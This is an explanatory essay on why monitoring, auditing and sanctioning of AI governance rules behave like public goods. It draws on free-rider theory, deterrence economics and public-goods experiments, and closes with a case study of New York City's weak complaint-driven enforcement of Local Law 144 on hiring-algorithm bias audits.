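# Monitoring and Enforcement of AI Governance Rules as Public Goods

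## Why checking and punishing are public goods

AI governance rules are the laws, contracts and voluntary commitments that limit what companies may do when they build and sell artificial intelligence. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, New York City's law on hiring algorithms, and some developers' voluntary safety promises. A typical rule requires a company to test a model before release, publish certain documents or report accidents. Someone then has to check whether the company complied, and act if it did not. That means paying for engineers, lawyers, computing time for tests and sometimes years of litigation. Most of the benefit goes to people who pay none of the cost, so each company, agency or government has some reason to leave the work to others.

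Checking and punishing consist of monitoring, auditing and sanctioning. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about whether companies follow a rule, as when a regulator logs reported accidents. Auditing is a structured examination, by an outsider, of whether one organisation meets a stated standard. Sanctioning means penalising a rule-breaker with a fine, an order to stop, or the loss of market access. These tasks require different skills and powers. A university laboratory can monitor what chatbots tell the public but cannot fine anyone, and a court can fine a company without knowing much about how to test a model.

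### What kind of good each one is

Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can exclude people who don't pay and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. With a public good, the supplier can't exclude anyone, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Street lighting is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. A lamp shines on everyone in the street, and one more pedestrian does not dim it. A club good, such as a theatre performance, can be shared by many people, but the supplier can exclude those who don't pay. With a private good, such as a sandwich, the supplier can exclude non-payers and one person's use leaves less for others. A free rider is a party that enjoys a public good without paying its share of the cost.

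Enforcement produces several things, and not all of them are public goods. If a tester publishes a finding that a hiring tool rejects older applicants, any customer, journalist or foreign regulator can read it without using it up. The finding is a public good, but the tester bears its whole cost.

If the same finding appears only in a confidential audit report, it becomes a club good. The auditor can sell the report to subscribers, or the developer can show it to selected customers. Selling access solves much of the payment problem, but most of the people affected by the tool never see the report.

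It is much harder to exclude people from the benefits of deterrence. If a developer runs its safety tests because it fears a fine, everyone whom an untested model might have harmed is safer, including people in countries that contribute nothing to the regulator's budget. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) describes a similar spillover from private spending against crime. When one person spends more on catching offenders, this presumably helps to solve offences against other people too.

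Fine revenue is a private good, because a dollar that goes to one treasury cannot go to another and the collector can exclude everyone else from it. This gives the collector a self-interested reason to enforce, which is the idea behind giving informants or plaintiffs a share of a penalty. But the incentive fits the purpose of enforcement poorly. It favours pursuing breaches that are easy to prove, whether or not they do much harm, and a penalty that deters every breach raises no revenue.

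The inputs to enforcement are also private goods. An engineer who is auditing one company cannot audit another at the same time. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish between the inputs and results of safety research. People can use up and withhold talent, funding and computing power, while the resulting knowledge often behaves like a public good. Similarly, a funder of enforcement pays for private inputs to produce a largely public good.

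### Ten developers and an $8 million bill

Suppose that ten developers have all agreed to test their models before release. Testing is slow, so any of them could get ahead by skipping it. Each would gain $3 million a year if someone kept the others from cheating, because it would stop losing sales to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) includes, among the questions a developer faces, whether it can verify that its competitors follow best practices. An inspection scheme that would prevent the cheating costs $8 million a year. The developers would gain $30 million in total, so the scheme is well worth having.

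No developer will pay for the scheme alone, because that would mean spending $8 million to gain $3 million. If all ten split the bill equally, each pays $0.8 million and comes out $2.2 million ahead. But each can see that if it stopped paying and the scheme survived, it would still gain $3 million and be $0.8 million better off.

Here is how the figures change as developers drop out, if those who remain cover the whole bill (in millions of dollars a year):

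| Developers paying | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.20 | – |
| 9 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | −5.00 | 3.00 |

Three payers still come out slightly ahead, but two would lose money and close the scheme. So when only three are left, each has a reason to stay. The situation is therefore not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which holding back is the better choice whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who might avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund, yet join a vigilante group if there were no police. Three developers could well band together and pay. But every developer would rather be among the seven that don't pay, so they may all wait for each other until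 nobody pays. People also hate being taken advantage of, and a board might refuse to spend $2.67 million partly for the benefit of seven rivals, even if refusing leaves its company worse off.

Differences in size can help get the scheme funded. If one of the ten were much larger and stood to gain $9 million, it would pay for the whole scheme itself and come out $1 million ahead, while the other nine would pay nothing. Olson (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on the theory he set out in a 1965 book. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might do this for AI safety, setting and enforcing standards mainly for their own purposes while others benefit.

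A developer that drops out of the scheme may still follow the testing rule fully but not contribute to enforcing it on others. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing free riders is itself a public good, so people who follow the rule may still leave the punishing to others.

The obvious fix is to penalise non-payers as well. If a developer that stops paying loses $1 million worth of membership privileges, dropping out no longer saves it anything. But then someone has to track who paid, expel the developer that didn't, and argue with its lawyers, and each member would prefer that another member did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties in general as exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, since policing uses resources that a better-motivated group would not need to spend. "More tolerable" seems right here, because chasing ten unpaid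 invoices costs far less than inspecting ten laboratories.

In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, Oliver (2014, first published in 1980) argues that punishments are effective when a group needs everyone to cooperate, while rewards are effective for motivating a small number of cooperators. The ten developers need both. The testing rule requires all ten to cooperate, which suggests using penalties. Funding the inspectors takes only three, so a reward such as a seat on the scheme's board might be enough. Oliver also warns that groups often apply punishment unevenly and in cycles, and that it can create hostility that disrupts the cooperation it enforces.

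The second-order problem may be milder than it looks. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in sanctioning was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following the rule, and concluded that hypocrisy may help start collective action. This is plausible in the example because each developer gains when the others show restraint, so even one that plans to skip its own tests has a reason to support inspections of its rivals. How far that support extends when it costs a developer $0.8 million is an empirical question, and laboratory experiments on punishment have tested versions of it.

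### How large a penalty has to be

So far the scheme has simply kept developers from cheating, without any account of how. Becker supplies one. A company that breaks a rule gains an amount *Y*. With probability *p* the authorities detect the breach and penalise it, which costs the company *f*. Its expected utility from breaking the rule, where *U* stands for how much it values a given sum, is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

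If the company cares only about its average monetary result, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Breaking the rule then pays whenever *Y* is larger than *pf*, and deterrence requires that

*p* × *f* ≥ *Y*

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the company has to pay it. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, for an expected penalty of $100.

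Now suppose that skipping a set of safety tests saves a developer $20 million. A single fine of $1 million cannot deter this, because even if the regulator catches every offender, the developer pays $1 million to save $20 million. But if the law counts each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, and the developer goes 40 days without the tests, the total fine is $40 million, and a detection probability of one half is just enough. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the total has to reach $200 million, or $5 million for each of the 40 days. How the law counts violations can therefore matter more than the fine it sets for each one.

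The condition changes if the company cares about risk as well as the average outcome. A cautious company needs less deterrence than the condition implies, and a risk-seeking company needs more. Becker cites evidence on seven serious crimes in the United States that offenders usually respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, people who like risk behave this way. Those crimes included burglary and car theft, so the finding may not apply to corporate boards.

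A legislature can raise the penalty, *f*, by changing a number in a bill, but raising the probability of detection, *p*, requires paying inspectors every year. If offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, the cheapest policy in theory is an enormous penalty with almost no detection. Becker thought that this creates continual political pressure to spend little on police and compensate with harsh punishments.

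Harsher punishment can make up for less detection only to a point. Judges and juries may be reluctant to convict, and an offender cannot pay more than it owns. Stigler adds that if a minor offence carries the same ruinous punishment as a major one, nothing discourages the offender from committing the major one. So the probability of detection, *p*, has to stay well above zero. Somebody has to fund that detection, which raises the problem of the ten developers again.

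### Why taxation does not settle the matter

Governments have long dealt with this kind of problem by taxing people, which is how they fund the police. Olson describes the devices that hold large voluntary groups together, such as compulsory union membership, as functionally equivalent to taxes. Why can't a state tax the developers, or everyone, and hire the inspectors itself?

A government can tax developers to fund enforcement, so it need not rely on each one to chip in. Some taxpayers will evade the tax, but ten large companies are easy to find. The legislature must still decide how much to spend. Stigler points out that complete enforcement would be enormously expensive, so society normally gives its agencies budgets that allow only a much lower level. Some of that shortfall is sensible, but he also notes that varying an agency's funding is much easier than amending a statute. A legislature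 can pass a strict law, take the credit, and then leave the agency with too few staff to apply it. Stigler himself regarded the power to vary enforcement through funding as desirable flexibility.

Lobbying over the regulator's budget is also lopsided. A handful of developers might each save millions of dollars from a weaker regulator, while the benefits of a stronger one are spread over a whole population, in which hardly anyone gains enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Olson argued that small groups of large firms organise fairly easily, while most consumers and taxpayers never do. Someone who acts alone for the common good gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

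Oliver disputes Olson's reasoning about group size, and has published an algebraic proof that Olson's equations do not depend on it, contrary to Olson's text. If each developer gains $3 million however many developers there are, a member of a group of one hundred faces the same choice about buying the scheme alone as a member of a group of ten. Group size matters when a fixed total benefit is divided among more members. Safety from a dangerous model is not divided this way, because one citizen's safety takes nothing from another's. The public is weak in budget fights more because each citizen has little at stake compared with the cost of lobbying than because there are many citizens. Olson's practical conclusion about dispersed taxpayers therefore still mostly holds.

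Monitoring and enforcement are not bound to be underfunded just because they are public goods. Politicians can build careers by delivering what a large, unorganised public wants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such political entrepreneurship as one way groups overcome free-rider problems.

A government also cannot tax other countries. If one country pays for a thorough inspection of a model that people use everywhere, the rest of the world benefits, and no world treasury exists to collect the other countries' share of the cost. Blomquist and colleagues argue that states, like companies, may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others have paid for. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their activities to places with lighter rules. Governments are then in the same position as the ten developers, but they must also decide how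 to share the cost among countries of very different wealth.

### Whose effort decides the outcome

How much one country's neglect matters depends on how countries' efforts combine. In some tasks, the result depends on the total effort. If thousands of employers use hiring software, each additional inspector covers a few more of them, no matter who pays the inspector's salary. Because the total barely changes if one small contributor does nothing, small contributors are tempted to leave the work to others.

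For other tasks, only the best single effort counts. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified. A breakthrough needs to happen only once, and then everyone can use it. A single rich government or company might pay for it alone, like the developer with $9 million at stake. The risks are that everyone waits for that party to act, or that the inventor keeps the method secret.

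In other tasks, the weakest effort sets the level for everybody. Blomquist and colleagues compare these to disease control, where surveillance has to cover every country because an outbreak in one can spread to others. Suppose that a developer can train its model in either of two countries, that skipping the tests saves it $20 million, and that both countries impose a penalty of $40 million. The strict country detects 60% of violations and the lax one 10%, so the expected penalties are $24 million and $4 million. The developer therefore chooses the lax country, and would still do so if the strict country raised its detection rate to 90%. If the strict country instead spent the same money on inspectors for the lax country and raised the rate there to 50%, skipping the tests would not be profitable in either country. In this type of case, the strict country's money does the most good abroad,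 though that may be hard to explain to its taxpayers.

### Other explanations for weak enforcement

When nobody enforces a rule, free riding is only one possible reason, and the evidence often fits several at once.

Enforcers may not know how to check whether AI developers follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people outside an AI developer are often ill-equipped to judge whether its actions match its stated principles, and called for a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. If lack of technical knowledge is the main obstacle, even a diligent, well-funded agency will miss breaches.

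Auditors may also know exactly which tests to run but have no legal right to see the model or the company's records. In that case, more money would achieve little, and the number of findings should jump once a law grants them access.

Weak enforcement can also be a political choice. Stigler suggested that the public sometimes does not want its laws enforced. His examples were drinking and speeding, where a community that considers the ordinary offence trivial can cut enforcement funds without changing the statute. If so, there is no shortage of enforcement in the economist's sense, because people are getting about as much as they want. One sign of this would be a legislature that rejects even cheap ways of enforcing the rule.

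Industry influence can also leave an agency with a small budget, so from the outside it can look identical to political choice. Stigler noted that regulated businesses may lobby to limit an agency's funding, and that they can burden the agency with so much costly work that it has to give up other controls. Knowing who asked for the cut and whether voters cared helps distinguish industry influence from political choice. Industry influence also overlaps with free riding, because companies win more easily when the public has not organised.

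If free riding alone explains a lack of checking, parties that know how to check, have the legal right to do so and want others to obey the rule will still hold back, because each expects another to pay. Checking should then start once a particular party has to pay for it, even if no one gains new knowledge or powers.

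## Laboratory experiments on who pays to punish

Since the 1980s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people will pay to punish rule-breakers when they could leave the job to someone else. They usually use the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives tokens and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. At the end, players exchange their tokens for cash.

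In one round, player *i* earns

*π*ᵢ = *e* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × *G*

where *e* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *g*ᵢ is the player's own contribution, *G* is the group's total contribution, and *a* is what each player receives for every token in the project. In Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, groups had four members, *e* was 20 and *a* was 0.4. Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6.

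Suppose three players contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three contributors finish with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. If the fourth player had contributed all 20 tokens too, each player would have finished with 32, and if nobody had contributed, each would have kept 20.

Without punishment, cooperation usually decays. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which players began by contributing 40–60% of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73% of players contributed nothing.

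### Punishing at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage to each round. Players saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Two points cost the punisher 2 tokens, and the cost rose to 30 tokens for ten points, which removed all of the target's earnings for the round.

If each of the three contributors above spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free rider loses 60% of its 44 tokens and finishes with 17.6, while the contributors have 22 each. But one contributor could keep its 2 tokens and leave the punishment to the other two. The free rider would then finish with 26.4 tokens, less than the 32 it could have earned by contributing, so the deterrent would still work. This is the second-order free-rider problem on a small scale. Players who cared only about money would never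 punish, and since everyone could predict this, the threat of punishment should not affect contributions.

The option to punish greatly increased contributions. The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without. In other sessions, the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher would almost never benefit from a free rider's later good behaviour. Contributions there averaged 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped immediately, before anyone had been punished.

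Anger seems to explain much of this. Players gave the heaviest punishments to those whose contributions fell furthest below the others' average. Fehr and Gächter also asked 33 people outside the experiment how angry they would be at a free rider in an otherwise generous group, and the median answer was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. In a 2002 follow-up, the two economists made sure that no players met twice, and let them pay one unit to take three from someone else. Players still punished each other, and contributions still rose.

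In the first round, groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, but reshuffled groups took until the ninth. An enforcement scheme could therefore look like a waste of money if its funders judged it too early.

### Agreements with and without penalties

Fehr and Gächter's players could not talk to each other. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner 1992) studied what happens when players can talk, punish, or do both. The game used a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, that is hard to keep people out of and that each user depletes. Eight players each decided how many of their 25 tokens to invest in the resource, and the group lost money if they invested too much in total. In some versions, a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents.

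Ostrom (1999) gives the results as shares of the most a group could have earned. The net figure for groups that set their own fines comes from her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009).

| What players could do | Earnings before fees and fines | Earnings after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fine, but not talk | 39% | Gains wiped out |
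| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own rules and fines | 93% | 90% |

Players did better when they could only talk than when they could only fine each other. Those who had only fines used them too much, and some who had been fined took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them.

The 93% comes from only four groups, all of which had chosen to adopt fines. Two other groups had the same opportunity but failed to agree, and they earned 56%. The four groups may have contained more cooperative people, so it is hard to know how much of the difference the agreement caused.

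### Paying into a fund in advance

Developers or taxpayers pay for an inspectorate before anyone knows who will cheat; developers rarely fine one another. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested a similar arrangement with Japanese players in groups of four. Players could contribute to a shared project and also pay into a fund that penalised the least cooperative member. They paid into the fund, and those who trusted others least were especially willing to support a strong one. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of North Americans, who cooperated more than the Japanese players when there was no fund but contributed about as much to the fund when there was one.

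The ten developers' inspection fund costs just as much in a year without breaches, so a developer that stops paying still saves its share. If the developers instead punished each other directly, a developer unwilling to punish would save nothing that year, because there would be nobody to punish. Some theorists have therefore argued that, under direct punishment, the second-order problem nearly disappears once almost everyone complies. Fehr and Gächter's results fit this argument, since groups gained on net in the later rounds, when they punished less.

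The argument applies to sanctioning much better than to monitoring. Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments saw everyone's contributions on a screen for free. A developer cannot see its rivals' safety tests this way, and someone must keep paying to check them even when nothing is wrong with them.

In 2010, Karl Sigmund and co-authors used a mathematical model to compare punishment paid for by a shared fund with punishment by individuals. Players in the model tend to copy whoever earns more. Those who contribute to the project but not to the fund earn slightly more than those who pay for both, so others copy them, the fund shrinks and free riders return. If the fund also penalises people who don't pay into it, they no longer earn more and the fund survives. This result is stable but somewhat wasteful, because a law-abiding population keeps paying for punishment it seldom needs.

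In a 2012 experiment, Arne Traulsen and co-authors offered players both systems. When the fund also punished people who didn't pay into it, most players chose it over punishing individually, although it cost them money even if nobody cheated. Yamagishi's players had paid into a fund without the threat of that second penalty, so a fund need not collapse quickly in a group of four. Funds are harder to establish in large groups. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) note that punishment funds rarely emerged in earlier models of very large populations. In their own model, a second fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for punishment, can get a punishment fund started, and the rewards eventually disappear.

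A supervisory fee, which regulated companies must pay towards the regulator's work on them, removes the choice that destroys the fund in Sigmund's model.

### Punishing the wrong people

Players sometimes punish high contributors as well as free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with students in sixteen cities, and in some of them low contributors punished high contributors heavily. According to *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, such punishment is more common where surveys find weaker norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law. Among AI developers, the target might be a company that publishes reports of its own accidents and so makes its silent rivals look bad.

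Punishment can also enforce harmful rules, so high compliance is poor evidence that a rule is good. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing harmed the group. In one version, contributions averaged 3.4 units a round with punishment and 0.7 without.

One possible remedy is to impose a fine only when a majority of the group agrees, an idea that *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* draws from earlier experiments. This would restrain a single vengeful player, but it would not help a careful developer in an industry where most companies cut corners.

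### Who does the monitoring in lasting commons

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, the monitors were usually users or answered to the users. Penalties started very low and increased if someone kept breaking the rules. Ostrom cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems have most of the features she identified and failed ones do not.

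Legal protection by itself made little difference to forest density. Among 163 forests, the 76 that governments had designated as protected were no denser than the rest. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, by contrast, groups that monitored more had denser forests. Causation may partly run the other way, since people have more reason to guard a dense forest.

Enforcement from outside can do worse than no enforcement. In a field experiment in Colombia, players from five villages harvested from an imaginary forest under a set limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They took more than players from five other villages, who had no rule but could talk to each other. One interpretation is that an outside rule weakens people's own restraint, and inspections were so rare that the expected penalty may have been too small to make up for the loss.

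How far Ostrom's findings apply to AI depends on who counts as a user. In a fishing village, the people who need watching also go hungry if the fish run out. AI developers gain when their rivals show restraint, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on outsiders, and monitors who answered only to developers could neglect it. Penalties that start low also suit a late report much better than the release of a model that could do irreversible damage.

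### From students to companies

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments earned about $34 each for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. The same students behaved differently when the experimenters added or removed punishment, which is good evidence that punishment caused the difference and some reason to expect people outside the laboratory to react in the same direction. Ostrom reports that fishers at a Brazilian lake who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

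But those fishers were individuals deciding for themselves. A company's board has to justify its spending to shareholders and may find anger a poor justification. An agency official punishes with public money, so the personal cost is different too. Fehr and Gächter's players could not appeal a punishment or find out who had ordered it, whereas a large developer can sue. The amounts that students paid are therefore weak evidence of what a company or an agency would pay.

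### Regulators who may not regulate

In most of these games, punishment is automatic once players have paid into the fund. Real regulators, however, can take the money and do very little. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes this possibility in a mathematical model. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers whether to bear the cost of following safety rules, and regulators whether to bear the cost of enforcing them. Members of each group tend to copy those in the group who are doing better.

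A regulator receives its funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it does its job. Its gain from enforcing rather than shirking is

−*c* − *t*(1 − *s*)*v*

where *c* is the cost of maintaining enforcement, *t* is the share of users who trust AI, *s* is the share of developers who comply, and *v* is the cost of punishing one that does not. The result is always negative, so regulators end up shirking. Raising the fine on developers changes nothing, because the fine does not appear in the regulator's calculation. Developers then ignore the rules. Users adopt the unsafe AI anyway if it still benefits them on balance, and reject it if it doesn't.

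Suppose that the government pays the regulator a reward *r* for each unsafe developer it catches. The gain from enforcing becomes

−*c* + *t*(1 − *s*)(*r* − *v*)

In one simulation, *c* is 0.5 and *r* − *v* is 1.5. If all users trust AI, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers cheat. The reward for enforcing, like revenue from fines, falls as more developers comply. When compliance rises above two-thirds, regulators enforce less, more developers cheat, and the cycle repeats.

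Discerning users can break this cycle. If they adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, a regulator that shirks loses its funding, *b*. The gain from enforcing is now

−*c* + *bt* + *t*(1 − *s*)(*r* − *v*)

When every developer complies, the last term is zero, and enforcing is still profitable as long as *bt* is greater than *c*. Alalawi and colleagues set *b* at 4. With *c* at 0.5, enforcing is profitable if more than one user in eight is discerning and willing to adopt AI. With *c* at 5, enforcing a rule that everyone follows loses money even if every user is discerning and willing to adopt AI. Discerning users can then make matters worse in one respect, by turning down AI that would have benefited them even without proper regulation.

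The high-cost case is realistic for the most advanced AI models, since evaluators need expensive computing hardware and compete with developers for the same experts. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise promising evaluators and build their own capacity to assess these models. Their model leaves out some pressures on real regulators, including developers' ability to move to a country with lighter rules.

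It also assumes that users get accurate information about regulators for free. In reality, somebody has to examine the regulators' work and publish the results, which are also a public good. Alalawi and colleagues would divide this job between public institutions, academics and commentators, all of whom would need funding too.

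## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and enforcement by complaint

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it that July. For the next two years, the department relied mainly on complaints, investigating when someone reported a breach. This approach costs an agency little because the people who complain do much of the monitoring in their own time, but DCWP received very few complaints.

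### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A program that ranks résumés can qualify even if it only decides who gets an interview. Spreadsheets and junk email filters are not covered.

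Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and repeat the audit every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use an automated tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"), but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although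 other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer would save $50,000 a year by ignoring the law, counting the auditor's fee and the risk that a bad audit result leads to a lawsuit. Even if the department always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would exceed the saving only if the chance of being caught were above about 9%.

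### How an employer can fall outside the law

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

The law covers a hiring tool if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight in decisions, an interview 30% and work experience 30%. If the employer weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule anything, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and many of the same people will get the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a similar example, in which a company uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language but considers other factors equally important. If the hiring manager in fact pays most attention to the AI, people outside the company would probably not find out.

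The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to report it to the city. An outsider who visits its website and finds no audit therefore learns very little. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, which have different consequences under the law:

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | Lawful |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Lawful if the decision is correct |
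| It sends notices by email or post | Lawful, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Breach if they are not "clear and conspicuous" |
| It uses a covered tool and has never heard of the law | Breach |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Breach |
| It has an audit of a covered tool but keeps it private | Breach |

Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that publish audits, but they cannot work out what share of employers are breaking the law, because they don't know how many the law covers.

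### Searching 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

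The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Twenty-six firms replied to the emails, and 23 said the law did not apply to them, though some of these may have been right. One of the other three said it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs in order to comply. An employment lawyer quoted in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* said other employers had given up AI tools too. The law therefore changed some companies' behaviour even without visible enforcement.

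Some employers seem to have kept unfavourable results to themselves. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level. Some auditors also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise this, since a published ratio of 0.7 is useful evidence for anyone suing the company.

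A larger collection of reports makes the pattern less clear. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits*. The reports contained 116 audits, and 53% of those audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier count, because one audit contains many ratios, but it means many employers published unflattering numbers.

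Gerchick and colleagues also found faults that an outsider can see without knowing how an employer weighs a tool's scores. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find this date for 86% of the audits. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the tool. As of mid-2025, they knew of no enforcement action by the department.

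### The Comptroller checks the department

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, concluded in a December 2025 report that the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

The department had received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. RiskTemplate reports that only three of twelve calls reached the department, while eight went to the state labour department and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also says that 75% of the calls were misdirected.

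The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

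The department had found these 32 companies in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those organizations had paid for the search, and the city used their results for free, as is supposed to happen with a public good. But the department looked only at employers that had already published something, so a company that used a covered tool and published nothing ran almost no risk of a review.

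In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to write clearer filing instructions, train staff, track complaints and review bias audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its claim about non-compliance is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and rarely receives any would see little evidence of violations whether or not they were common.

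### Why so few people complain

The broken helpline explains only a little of the shortage of complaints. Even if only a quarter of complaints got through, the two recorded would suggest that people tried to complain about eight times in two years, in a city of more than eight million.

A bigger obstacle is that rejected applicants rarely know software assessed them. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. Someone who received no notice will usually know none of this, so an employer that fails to notify candidates also makes a complaint less likely. Even a proper notice need not name the product. Connecticut will require notices to include the tool's trade name from October 2027, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but the state does not require bias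 audits. The complaint channels in the EU's AI Act also depend on people realising that an AI system affected them.

Applicants who do know have little to gain from complaining, because the fine goes to the city and a complaint does not get anyone the job. An applicant who suspects discrimination has more reason to go to the city's Commission on Human Rights, because the department refers discrimination claims there and enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify.

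Suppose that preparing a complaint takes three hours, which an applicant values at $90. If the complaint reaches the department, there is a one-in-ten chance that the employer will replace a biased tool, which would benefit each of the next 2,000 applicants by $5 on average. The expected benefit is $1,000, far more than the $90 cost, but the applicant's own share is only 50 cents, even if they apply again. About 180 applicants would have to split the cost to break even. Rejected applicants are mostly strangers, unlike the three companies in the earlier example of ten developers, which knew each other and could profitably fund an inspection scheme. Some other laws make reporting more worthwhile by giving informants a share of the penalty.

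Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments punished free riders at their own expense, but they could see what everyone had contributed. A rejected applicant usually gets only an email or no reply, and can't tell from that whether the employer followed the law.

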